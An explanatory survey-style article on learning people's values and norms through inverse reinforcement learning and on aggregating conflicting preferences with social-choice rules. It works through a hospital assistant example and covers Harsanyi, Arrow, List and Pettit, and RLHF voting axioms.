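Both studies assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this reasonable in some fields, including parts of medicine, but think it may fail in a multicultural society. Fairness, for instance, can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. In the society study, the simulated agents all shared one true grounding, so the coherence of only 0.748 for comfort in the car test must have come from imperfect learning. With real people, the same figure could also mean that they understood comfort differently.

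An assistant that wrongly assumes people agree on what values mean can mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in priorities. Suppose a third patient has weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.45 for privacy, but finds the movement sensor almost as intrusive as a camera, so she gives the compromise 2 units of privacy instead of 6. By her scores, close watching gets 5.5, an empty room 4.5 and the compromise 4.2, so she chooses close watching. Using the common grounding, the assistant would conclude that her safety weight is at least 0.6. Although she objected only to the sensor, it might then watch her closely in situations where she would prefer privacy.

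To detect this, the assistant would have to ask her about privacy separately from her overall preference, as the society algorithm does. It would also have to keep her answer when most patients disagreed. The team suggests personal groundings for future work, but these would make people's weights harder to compare, because a weight of 0.45 on privacy would no longer refer to the same thing for each patient.

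In both studies, a designer also names the relevant values in advance. If patients cared about dignity but the list contained only safety and privacy, the program would model their concern for dignity in terms of those two values. The team has tested a similar framework on real people's data, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

### Conflicting norms within one person

Ana herself may have conflicting commitments, such as being watched at all times and never being filmed in bed. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) infer how much weight a person gives each such norm. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. One norm might be "always: the camera is off", and another "the assistant stays outside until Ben calls".

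A reward that depends only on the present state cannot represent some of these norms. If Ben asks for privacy at nine, whether the assistant may enter at ten depends on what has happened since, and the present state may not record those events. Kasenberg and Scheutz also argue that explicit norms are easier for people to interpret and to apply in new settings.

When a person cannot satisfy every norm, the method measures how seriously each one is violated. The cost is the smallest discounted number of time steps that would have to be deleted for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy the norm. Suppose the camera should always be off, but it is on during the third and fourth of five steps. Deleting those two steps would leave a trajectory that satisfies the norm. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost is 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. The total cost of a trajectory is then

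w₁ × cost of violating norm 1 + w₂ × cost of violating norm 2 + …

The program looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, under which the demonstrator's behaviour is as close as possible to behaviour with a low total cost.

In a test on a 3 × 3 grid, an agent started in the bottom-left square. One norm required it always to be in the top-left square (the "good" square), and the other never to be in the square between that and the start (the "bad" square). Moves went astray 20 per cent of the time. If the agent gave little weight to avoiding the bad square, it went straight through. As that weight increased, it took the central column, then the right-hand side, and finally stopped trying to reach the good square. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated each of these four patterns with ten runs of ten steps. They also gave the program two false norms, "never be in the good square" and "always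 be in the bad square".

| Agent's route | True weights: reach good, avoid bad | Recovered weights: reach good, avoid bad | Policy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad square | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | Yes |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | Yes |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | Yes |
| Gives up on the good square | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | Partly |

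The recovered weights were approximate, but they implied the right overall pattern each time. In the last row, the program gave the remaining weight of 0.066 to the false norm of never being in the good square. Reaching that square had value for the agent, but it gave up because the risk was too great, and the program inferred a preference for staying away. Similarly, a patient who gives up privacy entirely for safety could look like someone who dislikes privacy. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their setting for β caused the error, and they report that higher settings gave better results but took longer.

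The method also assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally by their own norms. It treats every action that someone has taken at least once in a situation as equally acceptable. If Ana's situation was the same for a hundred nights and she covered the camera on only one of them, that night would count as much as the other ninety-nine combined. A single lapse could therefore change the inferred weights considerably.

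Finally, the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, the program has to evaluate every combination of norms it might suspend: four combinations for two norms, and more than a million for twenty. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the method impractical for real systems in its present form.

### Keeping the weights when the meanings change

Separating groundings from weights might let the assistant use one description of a person in many domains. The assistant would keep Ben's weight of 0.8 on privacy, learn what privacy means at night and during visiting hours, and combine the weight with those meanings. Similarly, Kasenberg and Scheutz's norm "Never be in the bad square" could apply in a new building if someone marked the bad squares there.

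Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' experiments don't test this kind of transfer, because the two simulated domains in each study have no values in common. "Comfort" appears in both papers, but it means avoiding fast roads in one and avoiding bumps in the other. A passenger who gives comfort a weight of 0.5 on the Shanghai roads need not give it the same weight on the bumpy ones. Oliveira and colleagues did transfer learned values from a task with onions to one with money, but they matched the meanings by hand.

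The main obstacle is that the effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the traveller takes the motorway. If time were measured in smaller units that made the efficiency scores ten times larger, the totals would be −38 and −43.2, and the same weights would favour the city route.

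The hospital could make this mistake when it adds visiting hours. Suppose that guarding Ben's door provides 10 units of privacy and 2 of safety, while leaving it open provides no privacy and 10 units of safety, because passers-by would notice if he collapsed. With his usual weights, guarding scores 8.4 and an open door scores 2. If the engineers scored privacy from 0 to 1 in this domain, guarding would score only 1.2, and the assistant would leave the door open.

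Learning Ben's weights afresh would not reveal the error, because his choices in one domain reveal only the product of a value's weight and the size of its unit. If he kept asking for a guarded door, the assistant would infer a privacy weight of at least 0.89 and might conclude that visitors had changed his priorities. Rescaling each value's scores to run from 0 to 10 in every domain would not help either, because far more privacy may be at stake in one domain than in another.

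Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' proof requires that a chain of comparisons connect all the trajectories. This condition suggests a remedy, though they haven't tried it across domains. The hospital could ask patients how a night under the camera compares with an afternoon of unwanted visitors, considering only privacy, and ask similar questions about safety. The answers would put both domains on one scale without using anybody's weights. The hospital would also need to observe choices in which safety and privacy conflict, or it could repeat the error from the Shanghai roads.

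Only then could the assistant test whether a patient's weights stay the same, which they may not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who generally prefers efficiency but puts sustainability first in densely populated areas. They propose separate sets of weights for different contexts, each with an explicit condition for when it applies. If Ana's choices about visitors still implied a lower safety weight after the hospital had matched the units, the assistant would need two sets of weights for her.

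## Combining conflicting rewards into one policy

Suppose the assistant has learned Ana's and Ben's rewards correctly and has put safety and privacy on the same scale for both. If they have separate rooms, it can watch Ana and not Ben. But if they share a room, one camera covers both beds, so the assistant needs an aggregation rule to choose one policy for both of them.

### Sum, minimum and product

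Let Uᵢ(π) be the total reward that person i can expect from policy π. Three common rules choose the policy with the highest value of one of these quantities:

- utilitarian sum: U₁(π) + U₂(π) + … + Uₙ(π)
- maximin: the smallest of U₁(π), U₂(π), …, Uₙ(π)
- Nash product: U₁(π) × U₂(π) × … × Uₙ(π)

The sum counts a one-point gain the same whoever receives it. Maximin depends only on the lowest score. The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950, counts equal percentage gains the same, so raising one person's score from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 4 to 8.

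For Ana and Ben, all three rules select the compromise. Its scores have a sum of 12, a minimum of 6 and a product of 36, compared with 10, 2 and 16 for either alternative. The rules give different results for the ward of ten patients in the earlier Borda count example. Six patients score plans A, B and C at 10, 3 and 2, three score them at 0, 3 and 2, and one scores them at 0, 1 and 2.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
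|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 28 | 20 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 19,683 | 1,024 |

Each rule leads to a different plan. Maximizing the sum leads to plan A, which gives four patients nothing, because the other six gain so much. Maximin leads to plan C for the sake of a single patient.

Optimising a sum can sacrifice some people's interests in practice too. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained a simulated traffic light to minimise the total number of stops, as a proxy for emissions. It learned to keep the light permanently green for one road and permanently red for the other, which kept the total low because each car on the red road stopped once and never moved again.

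Maximin has the opposite weakness when there are many people or objectives. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), note that with dozens of objectives, almost any action will make at least one worse. If doing nothing scores 0 on all of them, a strict maximin agent will usually do nothing. They propose adding up transformed scores instead. One of their transformations turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into 1 − e^x. Suppose an action benefits nine patients by 5 points each and harms a tenth by half a point. Strict maximin rejects it, but the transformed total is about +15.5, so the softer rule accepts it. If the tenth patient lost 5 points, the total would be about −131, and the softer rule would also reject it.

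### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to be described as maximising expected utility, and that the group's preferences are too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

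U_group = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + constant

The theorem does not determine the weights. Tripling Ben's reward has the same effect as tripling his weight, so both the hospital's original sum and one that counts Ben three times satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

Some critics also reject the assumption about the group. Suppose no compromise is available, so either Ana or Ben must get their last choice. Watching closely every night gives a sum of 10, and so does tossing a coin to choose between the two options. A utilitarian assistant has no reason to toss the coin, although many people would find that fairer. Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that one of the patients gets their last choice either way, but this doesn't explain why an equal chance should have no value.

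Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 concerns rules that use only rankings. It assumes at least three options and a finite number of people, who may rank the options in any order. The rule must turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent group ranking, subject to two conditions:

- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.

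Arrow proved that only a dictatorship can do all this, meaning that whenever one particular person prefers A to B, so does the group.

Majority voting doesn't always pick a winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one plan provides only 10 units of safety, a second only 10 units of privacy, and a third only 10 units of sleep. Three patients weight safety, privacy and sleep at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Two of the three patients prefer the safety plan to the privacy plan, two prefer the privacy plan to the sleep plan, and two prefer the sleep plan to the safety plan.

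Majority preferences can't form a cycle if safety and privacy are the only values and the patients agree on what each course provides. As the safety weight rises, the difference between two courses' scores changes sign at most once, so with an odd number of patients, the majority always agrees with the patient who has the median safety weight. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because many rankings are impossible, such as one that puts the compromise last. Cycles can occur again if a third value is added.

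Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings. Adding up people's utilities meets both of Arrow's conditions without a dictator, but it requires measuring the strength of each person's preferences in units that are comparable between people, and behaviour does not reveal those units.

### The size of a reward

Multiplying Ben's reward by 3 changes none of his behaviour, provided the observer also assumes that he chooses more carelessly. But it changes what the assistant does:

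| | Watch closely | Stay out | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben's score | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben's score × 3 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| New sum | 14 | 26 | 24 |

Ben's favourite option now wins. Under maximin, however, a larger reward can harm Ben, because it makes him look less badly off. If his reward is multiplied by 4, the lowest scores for the options are 8, 2 and 6. The assistant chooses the option with the 8, which is to watch both patients closely.

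Such factors don't change which option has the highest Nash product, since they multiply every option's product equally. Adding a constant to one person's scores can change the winner, however. Adding 20 to each of Ben's original scores gives products of 176, 56 and 156, so close watching wins. Bargaining theory avoids this problem by multiplying people's gains over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree. The hospital would then have to choose the fallback. If it were an empty room, Ben would already have his favourite option and no other would benefit both patients, so the assistant would stay out.

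Designers can normalise the rewards, or put them on a common scale, but every way of doing so involves an ethical judgement. The original table is already normalised because each patient's weights add up to one, which gives everyone the same amount of concern to divide between safety and privacy. Another method gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. The compromise then scores two-thirds for both patients and wins, however Ben's reward was scaled or shifted beforehand. This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which would be wrong if Ana risked a fatal fall and Ben only slight embarrassment.

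Normalised scores can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the hospital could show the camera's pictures on a screen in the corridor, which would provide 6 units of safety and −14 of privacy. Ana would score this at 2 and Ben at −10. Because Ben's scores now cover a much wider range, the difference between close watching and an empty room shrinks to a third of his scale. The normalised sums become 1.67 for close watching and 1.56 for the compromise, so the assistant would switch to close watching even though it would never use the screen.

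Korecki and colleagues use the exponential formula to convert each objective's scores for the possible actions into shares that add up to one. Ana's shares equal her choice probabilities under the maximum entropy model. Adding Ben's shares to hers gives 0.88 for each extreme and only 0.24 for the compromise. Their traffic light has only two actions, so there is no compromise that could get a low score this way, but there is one in the hospital.

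### Voting among moral theories

The scale problem also arises when ethical theories conflict. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider an agent that is unsure whether to maximise well-being or follow rules such as "never lie". Each theory gives every action a score, and the agent has a credence in each theory, meaning the probability that the theory is correct. If the scores were on a common scale, the agent could weight them by credence and add them up. Without a common scale, a theory that measured value in millionths of a unit would dominate the sum because its numbers would be larger. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore adopt a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its scores.

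They develop two methods. One is Nash voting, which gives each theory an equal budget to spend on votes for or against actions. It is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. Votes are weighted by credence, and each theory learns to spend its budget to its own advantage. A theory's influence does not grow when more is at stake for it. Compromises also tend to lose. If Ana's and Ben's scores belonged to two equally credible theories, each theory would spend its whole budget on its favourite action, and the compromise would get no votes.

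Variance voting replaces strategic votes with normalised scores:

vote of theory i for action a = credence × (score of a − average score) / standard deviation

The average is over the actions available in a state, and the standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread across the states the agent meets. This method picks the compromise in the hospital example, even if one theory's scores are tripled. However, adding the corridor screen again changes the decision to close watching, which wins by 1.42 to 1.22 when both theories have equal credence and credence is left out of the totals. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise found that irrelevant options affected variance voting more than Nash voting.

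### Ranking policies by what they beat

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, measure what share of all possible policies each person considers worse than a proposed one, which avoids comparing the sizes of different people's rewards. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. The points for all policies, including random mixtures, form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A person's total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a flat cut through the proposed policy's point separates the policies they like less from those they like more. The share is the volume on the less-liked side divided by the total volume.

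With one decision and three courses, the polytope is a triangle with a course at each corner. Ana and Ben each prefer the compromise to two-thirds of the policies in the triangle, and an even coin toss between the two extremes to 37.5 per cent of them. Tripling Ben's reward doesn't change how he ranks the policies, so these shares stay the same.

One of the paper's rules, max-quantile fairness, looks for the policy that beats the largest share of policies in the eyes of the person for whom it does worst:

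1. The program picks a trial share, such as 50 per cent.
2. For each person, it calculates the reward a policy needs to beat that share of policies.
3. It checks whether any single policy gives everyone the reward they need.
4. It raises the trial share if such a policy exists and lowers it if not, until it has found the highest feasible share.
5. Among the policies that achieve this share, it picks the one with the highest total normalised reward, which makes the result Pareto-optimal.

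For Ana and Ben, the rule picks the compromise, with a share of two-thirds. Ordinary Borda count would leave the three courses tied, because it doesn't account for how close the compromise is to each patient's favourite.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, there is always one policy that beats at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of all policies for every person. With ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact figure is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is 44 per cent for the hospital's three courses. No higher general guarantee is possible, because if ℓ people each want a different one of ℓ actions, they cannot all do better.

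The guarantee is modest, because the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity always satisfies it, and finding that policy requires no information about anyone's preferences. In the hospital, the assistant would choose each course on a third of nights under this policy. The max-quantile rule often does much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

In the experiments, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, or none. Neglected warehouses became risky and then had incidents. Each person cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. They also reported the geometric mean of people's normalised rewards, which rises with the Nash product.

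| Rule | Gini: 5 people, one warehouse each | Geometric mean | Gini: 10 people, random warehouses | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin, then next lowest | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda by volume | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian sum almost ignored one person. But the researchers applied the sum and maximin rules to the raw rewards, which still included the random factors, and did not test a sum of normalised rewards. The results show how much arbitrary units can distort a decision, but not that ranking by volume is better than simpler normalisation. If the factors had reflected real differences in how much people suffered from incidents, ignoring them would also have been a mistake.

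Shares of volume also depend on the list of options. If the hospital adds the corridor screen, the max-quantile policy becomes a mixture that uses close watching on about 13 per cent of nights and the compromise on the rest. The normalised sum produced a larger change for the same reason.

The rule also depends on how a person ranks policies they would never choose. If the assistant has learned only that Ana prefers close watching, her safety weight could be anything from 0.6 to 1, and the compromise could beat anywhere from 100 to 60 per cent of the triangle for her. Alamdari and colleagues assume that IRL has already determined this ranking. They also say their methods need further work to handle more than thousands of people, states or actions.

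### Letting someone choose the weights

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep the weighted sum but learn its weights from comparisons. Their method first uses adversarial IRL to learn one reward function per expert from that expert's demonstrations. It divides each reward by the total earned by a policy that imitates the expert, which cancels a factor of 3 but not an added constant. The program then has to find a weight for each expert's reward:

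1. It starts with a broad probability distribution over possible weights and trains a policy on the average weighted reward.
2. From the policy's recent behaviour, it selects a pair of trajectories whose comparison would rule out many possible weights, whichever way the answer went.
3. It asks someone which trajectory is better, updates the distribution with the exponential formula for comparisons, and continues training.

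The first test used a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent had 75 steps, and a hand-written reward function rewarded it for time spent at the extinguisher. MORAL learned a second reward function from 50 demonstrations by a program that only rescued people. The researchers' program then answered 25 queries by choosing whichever trajectory saved more people, using firefighting time to break ties. The trained agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40 steps on the fire. An earlier method that learns a single reward function from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire, even with 1,000 queries. MORAL had the advantage of the hand-written reward function and the demonstrations. The test also had only one expert, so it involved no conflict between people.

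In the second test, an agent on a 16 × 16 grid had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers then answered 25 queries according to a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and repeated this for every ratio that can be made from 1, 2 and 3. Most policies came close to their targets, but those that emphasised deliveries broke more vases because the hand-written delivery reward had no term for vases.

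Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on the two experts' rewards alone and always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Both rewards discourage breaking vases and their weights cannot be negative, so no combination of them can encourage it, though this protection covers only what the experts agree on.

On everything else, whoever answers the queries settles the conflict. If Ana answered for the shared room and consistently preferred close watching to the compromise, her reward would get more than two-thirds of the weight and the assistant would watch both patients. If Ben answered, it would stay out. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that MORAL needs a single expert to choose the trade-off, and that technical methods alone cannot settle whose values an agent should adopt. MORAL makes the expert's choice easier to carry out, but the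 hospital still has to decide who that expert is.

### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models combine the preferences of far more people and know much less about each one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what voting theory shows about their methods. A standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, so it ranks plan B first for the ward of ten. But many developers first replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's answer. This seemingly routine data cleaning changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Plan A then moves into first place because it beats each of the others by six votes to four.

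Reward models can also violate basic voting axioms, the conditions that a reasonable voting rule should satisfy. One axiom, unanimity, requires that an answer everyone prefers gets the higher score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can violate unanimity even with complete data. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons may favour the answer that everyone ranked lower in a unanimous pair. Later work extended the result to richer kinds of model. These proofs don't establish how often such failures occur.

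Another axiom concerns clones, meaning answers that differ only in wording. Suppose someone adds two paraphrases of plan A to the ward's list, and patients choose between the three versions at random. Plan A then wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and plan B 52.5 per cent, so plan A overtakes plan B although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce such paraphrases. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that a reward model can be made robust to these effects by giving an answer less weight when many similar ones surround it, which requires someone to define "similar".

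Developers can also use maximin in training. They fit a reward model to each group, then train the language model to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. This addresses the concern that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority, which Gölz and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each group's reward has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to all of Ben's scores would make maximin choose close watching over the compromise. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as equally well off before they can identify the worst-off group.

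Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per annotator, developers cannot distinguish a population indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mixture of preferences, provided developers record which answers came from the same person.

Another alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, seeks a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other policy. It does not give each answer a single score. If three plans beat each other in a circle by equal margins, the policy chooses each a third of the time. On the ward of ten, it always chooses plan A, which is best on average but worth nothing to four patients.

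Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for average satisfaction when each person answers one comparison. With β = 5, that guarantee is 39 per cent, which equals the limit given earlier. For RLHF without a requirement to stay close to the original model, their proof guarantees only about 16 per cent.

A simplified version of their construction shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a fifth of users score answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest score A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority, which has little at stake, chooses another answer about 62 per cent of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as it would if everyone chose at random, even though its average score is 0.2 and the other answers average 0.08.

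### Whether any rule is neutral

A critic could object that all these methods replace the users' ethics with the designer's. Summing rewards allows a large gain for some to outweigh a serious loss for others, and maximin can let one person overrule nine. Normalisation treats people's stakes as equal, and the Nash product needs a fallback outcome against which to measure each person's gain. Letting users vote on the method would not help, because someone would still have to choose the voting rule.

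The usual reply is that a system serving several people has a rule for combining their preferences, whether or not anyone chose it. A pooled reward model applies Borda count even if nobody regards it as a voting system. Halpern and colleagues argue that stating the rule openly at least lets people examine its assumptions and compare it with alternatives. Some faults can also be ruled out without siding with Ana or Ben, such as ignoring unanimous preferences, which benefits neither of them.

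This reply is a convincing argument for making the rule explicit, but it doesn't establish who has the right to choose the rule. That matters more when the rules select different plans. For Ana and Ben, the sum, maximin, the Nash product and the max-quantile rule all select the compromise under the original scores, so the hospital could act without deciding between them. On the ward of ten, the sum, the Nash product and maximin select three different plans, and someone would have to answer to the patients for the choice.

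## Keeping decisions consistent across domains and over time

Once the hospital has chosen a rule, it still has to decide whether to apply it to each decision separately or to several together. For example, the assistant could apply maximin to nights and visiting hours separately, or to each patient's total from both. Deciding separately can leave every patient worse off than deciding jointly, even if each decision looks fair. Other inconsistencies arise when patients vote on related questions, discount the future at different rates or disagree about what will happen.

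### One rule, two domains

Suppose Ana and Ben share a room. At night, Ana's favourite arrangement gives her 9 points and Ben 0, while a compromise gives them 3 each. During visiting hours, Ben's favourite gives him 9 and Ana 0, and a compromise again gives them 3 each. All scores use the same units.

| Night | Visiting hours | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Compromise | 6 | 6 |
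| Ana's favourite | Compromise | 12 | 3 |
| Compromise | Ben's favourite | 3 | 12 |
| Ana's favourite | Ben's favourite | 9 | 9 |

If the assistant applies maximin within each domain, it chooses the compromise both times, because the alternative gives someone 0. Each patient ends up with 6. If it applies maximin to the totals, each patient gets 9.

Other rules have the same defect. The compromise has the higher Nash product in each domain, 9 against 0, but when each patient's points are totaled across both domains, choosing the compromise twice gives a product of 36, and choosing the other option twice gives 81. The max-quantile rule of Alamdari and colleagues, applied to each domain separately, would toss a coin between the two options and give each patient 7.5 points on average, but it gives each of them 9 if the assistant treats both domains as a single decision process.

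*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies groups that make several decisions together. For example, when a couple choose a restaurant and then a film, one of them may accept the other's favourite food in return for picking the film. The paper starts from proportionality, which entitles each of n people to at least 1/n of what they would get if they made every decision alone. If Ana made both decisions alone, she would get 9 at night and 3 during visiting hours, so her share is half of 12, or 6. Two compromises give her exactly 6, so proportionality doesn't rule out the waste.

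One of their methods lets people take turns to settle one issue each, which here gives both patients 9. But taking turns can also be wasteful. If each patient's favourite option gave that patient 10 and the other 0, and each compromise gave both patients 9, taking turns would give each patient a total of 10, while compromising on both issues would give each 18. Maximising the Nash product of the totals always gives a Pareto-optimal result, as does maximin if it breaks ties by the next-lowest total. But both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

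Conitzer and colleagues also assume that the group knows all the issues at the start. The hospital's assistant might give Ana her favourite at night, planning to compensate Ben during visiting hours, and then the ward might cancel visits. The assistant also needs a record of what each patient has already received. Without a record of the night's decision, it would choose the compromise during visiting hours and leave Ana with 12 points and Ben with 3.

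### Why the sum avoids this waste

With the utilitarian sum, the assistant doesn't need to predict later decisions or remember earlier ones. The patients' combined score is the night's score plus the score for visiting hours, so the assistant can maximise it by maximising each part separately. In each domain, a different patient's favourite beats the compromise by 9 to 6, so each patient ends up with a total of 9. Minimums don't add up in this way. Under this plan, the lowest score in each domain is 0, but the lowest total is 9.

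Few other rules have this property. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) considers groups that can choose either before or after they learn which problem they face. He shows that a rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto-optimal and satisfies a linearity condition, which makes choosing before equivalent to choosing after. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) adds that for two people, exactly the utilitarian rules with "egalitarian tie-breaking" qualify. Myerson's theorem is about uncertainty, so applying it to domains is an inference, but a small one, because an equal chance of facing either domain is worth half as much to each patient as facing both.

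The sum avoids waste only if each person's score has the same weight in every domain. Suppose the night staff count Ben's score four times, because he tends to lose out at night, and the daytime staff do the same for Ana. The compromise then wins by 15 to 9 in both domains, and each patient is back to 6 points. Normalising scores within each domain is also risky. At night, both options would get a normalised total of 1, even though Ana gains 6 points from her favourite and Ben loses only 3.

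Constant weights don't guarantee Ben a turn. If visiting hours offered the same two options as the night, choosing by the sum would give Ana 18 points and Ben 0 across the two domains. After ten such domains, the totals would be 90 and 0. The same problem left one road at Korecki and colleagues' junction on permanent red. They respond by polling the approaching drivers every five seconds about which objective the traffic light should pursue, and a majority or proportional vote sets the weights. A driver stuck at the red light could then vote for shorter waits instead of lower emissions. In the simulation, however, each driver's preference is fixed, and the weights change because different drivers arrive. Two drivers in the same position may therefore get different treatment depending on who else is there.

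### Principles from one domain, verdicts from another

Voting on each question separately can also commit a group to contradictory views. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
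| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. No method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements that includes everything it logically implies, if the method also meets three conditions:

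- It accepts any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives the same result if people swap views.
- It treats all questions alike, so that two questions with the same pattern of votes get the same answer.

The hospital could face the same problem, although the theorem isn't about machine learning. Suppose the assistant learns from three patients' choices at night whether a fall is serious enough to override privacy, from their choices about medical records whether relatives count as carers, and from their choices during visiting hours whether it should tell a visiting relative about a fall. All three patients think it should tell the relative exactly when the first two principles hold, and their views split as the three judges' did. An assistant that follows the majority on each question would accept both principles but conclude that it shouldn't tell the relative. If a relative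 then telephoned, the principles would imply that it should mention the fall, while the verdict from visiting hours would suggest that it shouldn't.

List and Pettit's theorem does not fully apply here, because it covers yes-or-no judgements and a reward function can express degrees. But the assistant still has to turn those degrees into a decision about whether to tell the relative, and the same problem can arise at that step if it uses a separate majority vote for each decision.

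The assistant could let votes on the principles determine the verdict, but this can override everyone. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would agree if the danger were serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has majority support, so a vote on the premises would approve it. People may also disagree about which judgements are the premises. A patient who is sure that relatives shouldn't hear about falls could use that as a reason to reject one of the principles.

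Another option is to act only on judgements with very broad support. With k questions, the group's judgements can't contradict each other if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. For the hospital's three questions, each judgement would need more than two-thirds support, so all three patients would have to agree, and the assistant would have no answer to any of the questions. The hospital could instead let one person decide whenever a contradiction arises.

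The problem can't arise in some groups. If an odd number of people can stand in a single line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. Like the earlier result about the median safety weight, this can fail when people disagree along more than one dimension.

List and Pettit note that earlier decisions can constrain later ones in the same way. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes on cuts to other spending in September, it can't treat the question as new.

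### People who discount the future differently

An assistant can also contradict its own earlier plans when the people it serves have different discount factors. Suppose Ana's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and the assistant adds up their discounted scores. Two plans start with the same action today. From tomorrow, plan A would give Ana 3 points more than plan B and Ben 4 points fewer. Today, plan A's advantage is 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.7, so the assistant adopts it. Tomorrow, the advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, so the assistant switches to plan B, although it has learned nothing new.

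*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that no ordinary combined reward can prevent such reversals in general. The proof starts from Harsanyi's assumptions, under which the combined value is a sum with the same weights in every situation, and adds the requirement that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans match tomorrow's ranking. If two people have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, today's ranking depends on the ratio w₁γ₁ : w₂γ₂ and tomorrow's on w₁ : w₂. These ratios are equal only if the discount factors are equal, so an ordinary reward works only for people who discount alike.

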